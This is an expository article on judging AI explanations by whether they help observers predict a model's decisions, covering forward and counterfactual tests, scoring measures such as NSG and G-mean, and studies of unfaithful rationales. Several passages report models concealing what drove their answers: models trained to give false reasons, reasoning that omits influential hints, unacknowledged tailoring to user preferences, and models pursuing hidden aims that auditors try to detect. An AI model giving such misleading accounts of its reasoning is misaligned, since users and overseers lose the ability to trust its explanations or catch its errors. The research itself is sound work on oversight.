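# Judging explanations of AI models by whether they help an observer predict the model's decisions

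## What does it mean to judge an explanation by prediction?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. Researchers can score an explanation by asking people how clear or convincing it is, or by testing whether someone who has it predicts what the model will do in particular cases better than they would without it. The second approach measures simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation.

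These tests involve a target model and an observer. The target model is the one whose behaviour needs explaining, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts loan applications. The observer tries to predict the target model's decisions. Early studies recruited people as observers. Many recent ones use a separate language model, often called a "simulator" or "predictor", because experiments with people are slow and expensive.

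Predicting a model's decisions is useful because nobody can run the model on everything it will meet in use, though for a single case one could just run it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a similar reason, among others, for wanting explanations, which is that no one can list every situation in which a system may fail at a complex task. An explanation that lets a person predict the model's behaviour in untried cases partly makes up for this.

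### What an explanation can look like

Training a neural network determines a large set of numbers called its weights. When the network processes an input, it computes more numbers, called its activations. The model's internals are its weights and activations, as opposed to its inputs and outputs.

A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a film review that a classifier has marked as negative, it might highlight "dull" and "overlong". LIME, a well-known method of this kind, varies the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME explanations with students by showing each student five features of the input with their estimated weights.

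Other explanations describe activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation in free text. A language model can also write its own explanation, usually called a rationale, either before its answer (a chain of thought) or after it.

The kinds of explanation differ in the access they require. Black-box methods, such as LIME or asking the model for its reasons, need only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods, such as the two autoencoders, also use its internals. Much of the current interest in prediction tests is in whether this extra access helps observers predict the model's decisions better.

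### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the target model's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. A plausible explanation may cite nothing that drove the decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow secret rules, and trained some of them to give false reasons for their answers. In their illustrative example, a model reads ten facts about a situation and answers yes or no on whether to break a safety policy. Its rule uses three of the facts, and it answers yes because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A faithful explanation names those three facts. The unfaithful one cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, which are all true of the situation and sound like good reasons, but the rule doesn't use any of them.

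Zhong and colleagues could tell the two rationales apart because they had planted the rule themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so no one can check an explanation against them directly. But one can check whether the explanation leads to correct expectations about what the model does next.

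An explanation can be faithful without helping an observer predict the model's decisions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a printout of a model's weights is a perfectly faithful account of how it computes its answers, but no human reader could predict anything from it.

### Eagles and penguins

Chen and colleagues also give the standard example of the test. Someone asks a model whether eagles can fly. The model answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who accepts this as the model's real reason will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. The experimenter then asks the model whether penguins can fly.

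The explanation is scored on whether the observer predicts the model's answer, even if that answer is false. If the model answers that penguins can fly, the answer is wrong, but the observer predicted it, so the explanation passes. If the model answers that they cannot, the answer is right but the explanation fails, because the model did not base its answer about eagles on a general rule that all birds fly, or at least not on one that it applies consistently. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already defined the observer's task as matching the model's output, whatever the true answer.

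A sensible explanation can still give the reader a wrong picture of the model. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and its explanation was that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. Anyone reading this would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. A person asked to rate the explanation would have had little to object to, because it was coherent and its background facts were correct.

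### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Prediction tests come in two forms. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the target model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer already knows the model's output on one input and predicts its output on a changed version of that input, called the counterfactual.

The term "counterfactual simulation" has changed in meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed showing people an input, the model's output and an explanation, then asking what would have to be different for the model to reach another output. An applicant whose loan the model has refused might want to know this. In Hase and Bansal's version, the experimenter makes the change and the observer predicts the result, which is easier to run in large numbers than a task that calls for creative answers. Most recent work follows their version, though *Towards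 a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) still uses the older definition.

Counterfactuals are attractive because a well-chosen change can isolate one suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain an animation script containing a small function, randomNum(max, min). The function rounds down a random number between zero and its first argument, then adds the second, so calling it with 10 and 2 returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually answered 2 to 9. One possible explanation is that Gemma relied on the parameter names, which suggest the ends of a range, instead of working through the arithmetic. If so, neutral names should remove the error. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

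An observer who had the explanation in advance could have predicted that drop. It is much less clear that a forward test would have picked out the explanation, because an observer given an unrelated script could often predict Gemma's answer by working out the correct one, and so score well without knowing anything about parameter names.

The two forms can overlap. The penguin question is the eagle question with one word changed, but it is also a new question, and Chen and colleagues use "counterfactual" for any related question on which the explanation has some bearing. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps a background passage fixed and changes the question about it. The observer predicts the target model's new answer twice, first from the original question and answer alone, then with the explanation added. The first score is the baseline, and the improvement over it is the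 uplift. Without the baseline, a high score might only mean that the model was easy to predict.

### Where the idea came from

The term "simulatability" is slightly older than the prediction test. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for a property of the model itself. A model was simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output, without a separate explanation. Lipton pointed out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow in this way than a compact neural network, which counts against the common view that some types of model are inherently understandable. Lipton also distinguished this sort of transparency from post-hoc explanation, which may tell people something useful about a model without revealing how it works. Later tests use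 the term mostly for post-hoc explanations, although Lipton had used it for a kind of transparency.

At the end of the same year, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defined a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The paper proposed summarising large collections of images by showing people typical examples (prototypes) together with unusual ones (criticisms). In a pilot study, participants saw six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to assign a new picture to the right group. According to the write-up, which Jitkrittum (2017) reproduced in slides for a journal club, accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 56% when participants had all the images to look through. There were only four participants and the results varied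 widely, so these figures are very weak evidence. The participants were also sorting pictures rather than predicting a neural network's decisions. The definition has lasted much better than the experiment, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the paper as the origin of the approach.

At about the same time, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was planning a large programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, listed several ways to measure whether an explanation works. Users' ratings of its clarity and usefulness came under "user satisfaction". A separate heading, "mental model", covered what the user had understood and included a "What will it do" prediction. The programme started in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence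 Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes experiments in which users performed a task with and without the system's explanations, so comparison with a baseline was part of the plan early on.

Doshi-Velez and Kim named the two simulation tasks in February 2017, but careful measurements came later. When Hase and Bansal ran their study in 2020, they knew of no earlier one that had measured counterfactual simulatability for a machine learning model, or that had compared forward predictions with a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. They tested explanations that used feature scores, rules and similar cases. In 2023, Chen and colleagues extended the counterfactual test to free-form language explanations, and also tried language models in place of human observers.

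### Why it returned in 2026

Chatbots can explain themselves fluently on request, but their explanations may be wrong. This matters most in alignment auditing, where investigators try to find out whether a model that seems helpful is pursuing a hidden aim. Such a model's own account of its aims is unreliable. This is a major reason for using white-box tools, which examine a model's internals, and laboratories have put considerable effort into building them.

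An auditor needs to know whether a tool reveals anything they couldn't have learned from the transcript, which records the model's inputs and outputs, or by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues warn that studies which ignore this can credit a tool with a discovery that the auditor would have made by prompting alone. One way to check is to give one observer the transcript and another the transcript and the tool, then compare how well they predict the model's decisions. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test three tools that read activations and found that none of them improved predictions. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares tools by whether they help an investigator uncover hidden behaviours, found that white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones.

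How much such results count against the tools depends on whether explanations should be judged by prediction, and researchers disagree about that. Colin, Fel and colleagues state the strong view in their title, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. On this view, prediction is the proper standard because someone who cannot predict a model has not understood it. Poché and colleagues treat prediction as a useful but partial check, since a language model acting as observer can score well by solving the task itself and barely using the explanation. A third view is that explanations should fit the model's mechanism. This is in line with a definition that the textbook chapter *Interpretability* takes from a 2017 work by Miller, which describes interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. A fourth view is that explanations should be judged by what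 people can do with them, such as whether doctors who have an explanation make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim favour this approach wherever there is a concrete application.

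## Why not trust explanations that convince people?

An explanation can convince people while being wrong about the model, and they usually have no way of noticing. Asking people whether an explanation convinces them is still appealing, because it is much easier than testing what the explanation allows them to predict and because it seems natural to consult the people who will use it.

A model can give a convincing but inaccurate explanation of even a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that perform addition with others that work like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and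 carrying, the method schools teach. A reader would have no reason to object to this explanation, although it omits the lookup table.

### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should not use human opinion to evaluate faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person would already have to know how the model reached its decision, and someone who knew that would not need the explanation. Raters can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason, so their ratings measure plausibility.

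The same objection applies to scoring explanations by comparing them with ones written by people. Human-written explanations describe how a person would arrive at the right answer, but an explanation of a model must also account for its mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here, because it has legal consequences.

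That argument was one of principle. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, later measured how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading it. Eighty people with university degrees read the step-by-step reasoning that two models had written for school-level maths problems. Each question highlighted one sentence of the reasoning and listed four earlier sentences as options. Deleting exactly one of the four would change the highlighted sentence, and participants had to say which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people who took longer did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but those answers were right only 40% of the time.

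In one problem, about a runner's sprints, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which looks like padding. The test is harsh, because deleting a sentence could count even if it changed only what the model wrote next and not the final answer. Still, it shows that readers can agree about how a piece of reasoning fits together and be wrong about how the model used it.

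Prediction tests can also involve people, but they avoid Jacovi and Goldberg's objection because researchers compare the observers' predictions with the model's actual output and don't ask for their opinion of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among existing tests of faithfulness. Prediction scores also come in degrees, which suits their view that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is.

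### Can people tell which explanations help them?

Ratings might still be a useful shortcut if people could tell when an explanation had improved their understanding. Hase and Bansal tested this in 2020 by asking 32 undergraduates to predict the decisions of neural networks. The networks either classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or used a table of personal details to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

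The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave the weights of five features. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same decision. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that led to the opposite decision. Prototype used a separate network that classified each input by its similarity to known cases. It showed the most similar case and any features that mattered to the match. Composite combined all four.

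In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students knew the model's output and the correct answer for the original input. They predicted the model's output on an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the model's decisions were wrong and half of the alterations changed its output, so students could not do well by always giving the correct answer or always predicting no change.

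This design also guards against a trick that Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined, in which an explanation highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. This would help users tell when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. It wouldn't help students in Hase and Bansal's tests, because in the forward test they never see explanations of the inputs they are predicting, and in the counterfactual test they already know whether the model was right about the original input.

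Hase and Bansal collected 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual responses. Without explanations, students correctly predicted the model's decisions about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they had explanations. It groups the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. Statistically significant changes are in bold. The last two columns show students' average ratings, out of 7.

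| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual | Rating (reviews) | Rating (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

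Only two changes are statistically significant, LIME's on the income data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. With twenty comparisons, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped, so these two results are not very reliable. Most of the estimates are uncertain by about ten points in each direction, so a method that appears useless may have helped a little. In the forward test, students also could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it difficult to rely on memory.

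One of the failures shows that an explanation can be easy to read but no help in predicting the model's decision. The model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new one. The model classified the new review as negative, which only 7 of 13 students predicted after seeing explanations of various kinds.

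Students rated the explanations by answering the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME was rated highest on both kinds of data, which fits its success on the income data. But Composite came second on both without clearly helping anyone, and Prototype came last on the income data. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students who rated an explanation higher then made better predictions from it. On the film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. A good rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has helped, although, as they point out, these results do not prove that there is no link.

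### Precision and plausibility

Hase and Bansal's explanations were mostly lists of words, weights and examples. One might expect people to be better judges of explanations in ordinary prose, but Chen and colleagues found otherwise. They ran their eagle-and-penguin test on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with language models writing up to ten related questions for each explanation. They set aside any question on which the explanation had no bearing. That omnivores can eat meat, for example, implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks. They scored each explanation on the questions that remained:

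- precision = the share of these questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's actual answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

An explanation is general when it applies to many different questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". The two scores are separate because an explanation can apply widely and still mislead. In practice they were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05.

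The first task used yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, with people as observers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In the second task, the model chose which of two replies people would prefer, and GPT-4 was the observer. Precision was higher, at 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. Both tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%, and Chen and colleagues considered 80% low. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. To check the measure, they made models justify answers the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

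They then asked people to rate the explanations for factual correctness and coherence, and compared the ratings with precision across four explanations of the same question. The correlation was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the statistic. Different raters' scores correlated at about 0.38, so the raters agreed to some extent about what made an explanation good, but their ratings were almost unrelated to whether the explanation led to correct predictions. With four explanations per question and at most ten test questions per explanation, the comparison is coarse and could have missed a weak correlation.

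A standard way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. If the ratings do not depend on precision, the training does not reward it. Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, concluded that optimising for human approval may not be enough to fix imprecise explanations. They did not train a model to test this. In principle, the training could even make inaccurate explanations more persuasive.

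### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Researchers can show that an explanation is unfaithful if they know what really caused the answer, and the simplest way to know is to introduce that cause themselves. In a hint experiment, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

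In an influential early experiment in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Anyone who believed such an argument would expect the model to give the same answer without the pattern, and would often be wrong.

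Newer models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, do mention hints, but not reliably. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to twelve models with downloadable weights and found rates from 40% to 90%. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, models mentioned it 36% of the time if it was their own supposed earlier answer, 54% if it was an expert's opinion, and 79% if it was an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

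These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Two ways of judging acknowledgement gave overall rates of 70% and 83% on the same responses. So there is no single rate at which models omit their reasons, although there were many omissions in all of these experiments.

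Models acknowledge hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, and the final answer may be all a user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keyword searches to examine 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in another 12% it appeared in neither.

In the most recent study, *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues examined final answers. They gave eleven leading models questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to finish by naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four attempts without it. Nine models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, credited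 71% and 55%, but they also credited 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini's statements are therefore very weak evidence of whether the suggestion mattered.

Hints can also reach a model indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) let fifteen models discover a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All fifteen models mentioned this less often when the preferences came from a software tool instead of the user's message. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preferences from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated them.

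An explanation that leaves something out may still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of these explanations are incomplete rather than false. Sampling 16 chains of reasoning per question instead of one raised one small model's measured faithfulness rate to almost 90% for a hint attributed to a professor. The rate rose less for two other models, and hardly at all for two other kinds of hint. Whether an explanation is incomplete or false matters for deciding if the model's stated reasoning played any part in its answer. It matters less to someone predicting the model from a single explanation, who will go wrong if the decisive factor is missing for any reason.

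Many researchers rely on such explanations anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 22% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the reasoning being faithful, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. Karvonen and colleagues were more careful with the explanations their investigating agent wrote after running several experiments to find the cause of each behaviour. They describe these explanations as "often compelling", but expected many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they scored predictions only against the measured results of the experiments.

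### What human judgement is good for

Explanations are for people, so one that nobody can understand is useless, however faithful it is. Readers can judge whether an explanation is clear and relevant to their question without knowing how the model works, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection does not apply to those judgements. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility is useful for some purposes, and ask researchers to say whether they are measuring plausibility or faithfulness.

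An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification misdescribes what the model did, but it can help a doctor check the diagnosis, and the doctor's opinion of the justification is useful too. However, the doctor may come to trust the model too much, or the justification may hide systematic errors in how the model reaches its diagnoses.

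Another defence is that people also rationalise their decisions, so it may be unfair to demand more of a model. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields one can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's account without checking it. They add that training can teach a model to conceal its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

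A prediction test with human observers already accounts for clarity and relevance where they affect prediction, because people will not predict better from an explanation that they cannot understand or that has no bearing on the case. This is less true when the observer is a language model, which might be able to use text that no person could follow. Ratings and comments are still useful for finding out why an explanation failed, because a low score may not show whether readers were confused or understood the explanation and were misled. The test also does not cover the doctor's need to check a diagnosis. An explanation could serve that need very well without helping anyone predict what the model will conclude about the next patient.

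## How is a prediction test built and scored?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a prediction test to evaluate the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. Their procedure is typical of recent tests:

1. They took cases from seven datasets, mostly records of people such as patients, employees and bank customers. They turned each into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether an employee will soon leave the company.
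2. They recorded the target model's answer and its explanation.
3. They chose similar cases as counterfactuals and recorded the target model's answers to those too.
4. They showed an observer the original case, the target model's answer and a counterfactual, and had it predict the target model's answer to the counterfactual. The observer then made a second prediction with the explanation added.
5. They compared both predictions with the answer from step 3.

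The observers were language models, instructed to predict the target model's answer even if its reasoning differed from their own beliefs.

One case described a married woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree who had recently started an entry-level sales job on low pay. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. The two original answers alone gave no reason to expect the models to differ. With each model's explanation, all five observers correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would switch to no and that Sonnet 4.5 would still answer yes.

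Predictions are easy to score when a question has two possible answers. Free-text predictions are much harder to score, because even an observer who understands a model perfectly will not guess the exact wording of its next summary. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing the model's real output with fakes and asking the observer to identify the real one, but this would test the explanation only if the fakes conflicted with it.

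### From predictions to a score

Mayne and colleagues use two measures:

- simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
- Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Simulatability gain is uplift measured in accuracy. NSG divides it by the largest possible improvement, since an observer who already predicts well has little room to improve.

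Suppose an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%. The gain is 0.10 and the observer was originally wrong 30% of the time, so NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 0.33. If another explanation raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, the gain is 0.03 and NSG is 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30. The first gain is more than three times the second, but the NSG scores are close because each explanation removes about a third of the observer's errors.

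An NSG of 1 means the observer makes no errors with the explanation, and 0 means the explanation doesn't change the observer's overall accuracy. A negative NSG means the explanation misleads the observer. It can go below −1. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the NSG is −2.

Both measures are net figures, so an explanation that corrects ten predictions and makes none wrong scores the same as one that corrects thirty and makes twenty wrong. The second is much riskier to rely on, so in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) also compare the predictions made with and without the reasoning case by case. They call a model's reasoning "actively helpful" where it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and "actively harmful" where it does the reverse.

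NSG becomes noisy when the baseline is close to 100%. Suppose an observer makes 200 predictions and gets 98% right without the explanation, which leaves four errors. If the explanation corrects two of them, NSG is 0.5. If it instead makes two correct predictions wrong, NSG is −0.5. With a baseline of 70% there would be 60 errors, and two predictions would change NSG by only 0.03. The baseline is also an estimate, and at 98% a one-point error changes the denominator by half. At 100% the formula divides by zero. Mayne and colleagues warn about this noise and say that observers and cases have to be chosen with it in mind. It also helps to report accuracy with and without the explanation next to NSG, so that readers can see how many errors there were to correct.

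### When accuracy misleads

If one outcome is much more common than the other, an observer can achieve high accuracy without knowing anything about the target model. Suppose a hint in the prompt changes the target model's answer in 10 cases out of 100, and the observer has to predict which ones. One observer never predicts a change and is right in 90 cases. Another reads the explanations and predicts 26 changes, of which 8 are real, and is right in 80 cases.

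| Observer | Changes found (of 10) | Unchanged cases recognised (of 90) | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a change | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0 |
| Reads the explanations | 8 | 72 | 80% | 0.80 |

Accuracy favours the observer who found nothing. The G-mean corrects this by combining recall, which is the share of real changes that the observer finds, with specificity, which is the share of unchanged cases that it recognises:

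G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

The first observer has perfect specificity but zero recall, so the product of the two is zero and its G-mean is also zero. The second has a recall of 8/10 and a specificity of 72/90, both 0.8, so its G-mean is 0.8.

Hase and Potts use the G-mean for tests with hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The hints in their training set changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, 35% of the time. The hints reserved for testing did so only 16% of the time. An observer who never predicted a change would be 65% accurate on the first set and 84% on the second, because the second set of hints was less persuasive.

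AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is useful when the observer gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the answer changed received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose an observer gives a 20% probability of change to every case where the answer changed and 5% to every other case. With a 50% threshold, this observer never predicts a change and has a G-mean of 0. But its AUROC is 1, because any threshold between 5% and 20% would separate the two groups perfectly.

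Neither recall nor specificity shows what share of the observer's predicted changes are false alarms. In the example above, 18 of the 26 predicted changes were false alarms. If only 1 answer in 100 changed, the same recall and specificity would produce about 25 false alarms for every real change. This matters to an auditor who has to investigate each predicted change.

Researchers can also balance the test cases. Hase and Bansal did this by making half of their alterations change the model's output. Mayne and colleagues balanced their counterfactuals by the true answers in the dataset, which is a weaker safeguard because the target model may still give the same answer in almost every case.

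### Choosing the counterfactuals

Changing one feature at a time is the simplest way to isolate a cause, but it cannot show whether an explanation captures how features interact, and it can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied an existing method of this kind to medical records, it produced a record of a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

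Other tests insert random words, for example before a verb or an adjective. This is easy to automate, but most random words are irrelevant to the decision, and some make the sentence incoherent. A model's decision on such a sentence may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues found that the questions GPT-3.5 wrote from the explanations were 68% more diverse, by their measures, than those from an older program that edited the original question without using the explanation. Even when they combined questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, observers could infer an answer to only about 59% of the general-knowledge questions.

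Questions based on the explanation are also better at catching false statements than omissions. If an explanation mentions only pork, the questions will tend to be about pork and may never vary a decisive factor that the explanation leaves out.

Chen and colleagues' instructions to the question-writing models contain an example of another problem. In one sample answer, a model's explanation is that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the bird could not balance a scale with a pea on it. The sample follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it, and the expected prediction is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

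Mayne and colleagues object that the explanation does not mention dollar bills. To predict the target model's answer, the observer has to know what that model believes a dollar bill weighs. If it believes 2 grams, it will answer no, and the explanation will fail the test even though the model applied exactly the reasoning it had described. If the observer and the model both know the right weight, the explanation gets credit for knowledge they already shared. A baseline can remove some of this undeserved credit, but it cannot correct for a failure caused by an unrelated belief. Chen and colleagues recognised this problem, but finding out what the model believed in each case would have taken too long, so they told observers to follow the explanation wherever it applied and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge.

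Mayne and colleagues avoided invented cases by using real neighbours, which are other records in the same dataset that differ from the original in at most two features. They first grouped numbers into ranges so that small differences, such as in age, would not count. Real neighbours are plausible, and they can differ in features whether or not the explanation mentions them. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation treated her occupation as the dominant factor and did not mention race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. Questions about occupation would not have exposed that omission. But because race and marital status both changed, the result does not show which one mattered. Changing one feature at a time could have separated their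 effects.

The method works best with data in tables. It leaves out records with fewer than ten close neighbours, so unusual patients or employees are less likely to appear in the test. For one target model, NSG fell steadily as the researchers raised the maximum number of differences allowed between a case and its neighbours from one to five. An NSG figure therefore describes how well an explanation works near the original case, and may overstate how well it works for cases further away.

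How much an explanation appears to help can depend on how the test question is edited. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared model-written questions with several planned edits to yes-or-no questions. One edit replaced a key term, such as asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. Another changed a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds". With a weaker language model as observer, replacing a term produced the largest uplift in four of six comparisons. With a stronger observer, changing the quantity produced some of the largest uplifts. Explanations helped the stronger observer little when the edit added background facts, because those facts already helped it predict the answers.

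To make their model-written questions harder, Hase and Potts kept only those on which the target model and the observer disagreed about the right answer, so the observer could not predict the target's answer by giving its own. This makes the test more sensitive to the explanation, but the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions, on which the two models would often agree.

### People, language models and trained stand-ins

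People are the natural observers for explanations meant for people, but they are expensive and often disagree. Chen and colleagues paid about $18 an hour, admitted only people who answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying test, and had three people judge each counterfactual. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 for general-knowledge questions and only 0.27 for questions about which reply people would prefer.

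Some of the disagreement was about what an explanation implies. One model said that a monkey would not outlive a human, and explained its answer by comparing their average lifespans. Some people thought this was enough to predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it was not, because the explanation didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

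GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.49 on general knowledge and 0.30 on preferences. GPT-3.5 agreed with them much less, at 0.34 and 0.06. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 instead of people for the preference task. The evidence for this substitution is weakest on that task, because people's agreement with each other was also low. Even if a language model and a person agree about what an explanation implies, the explanation may not improve the model's predictions as much as the person's.

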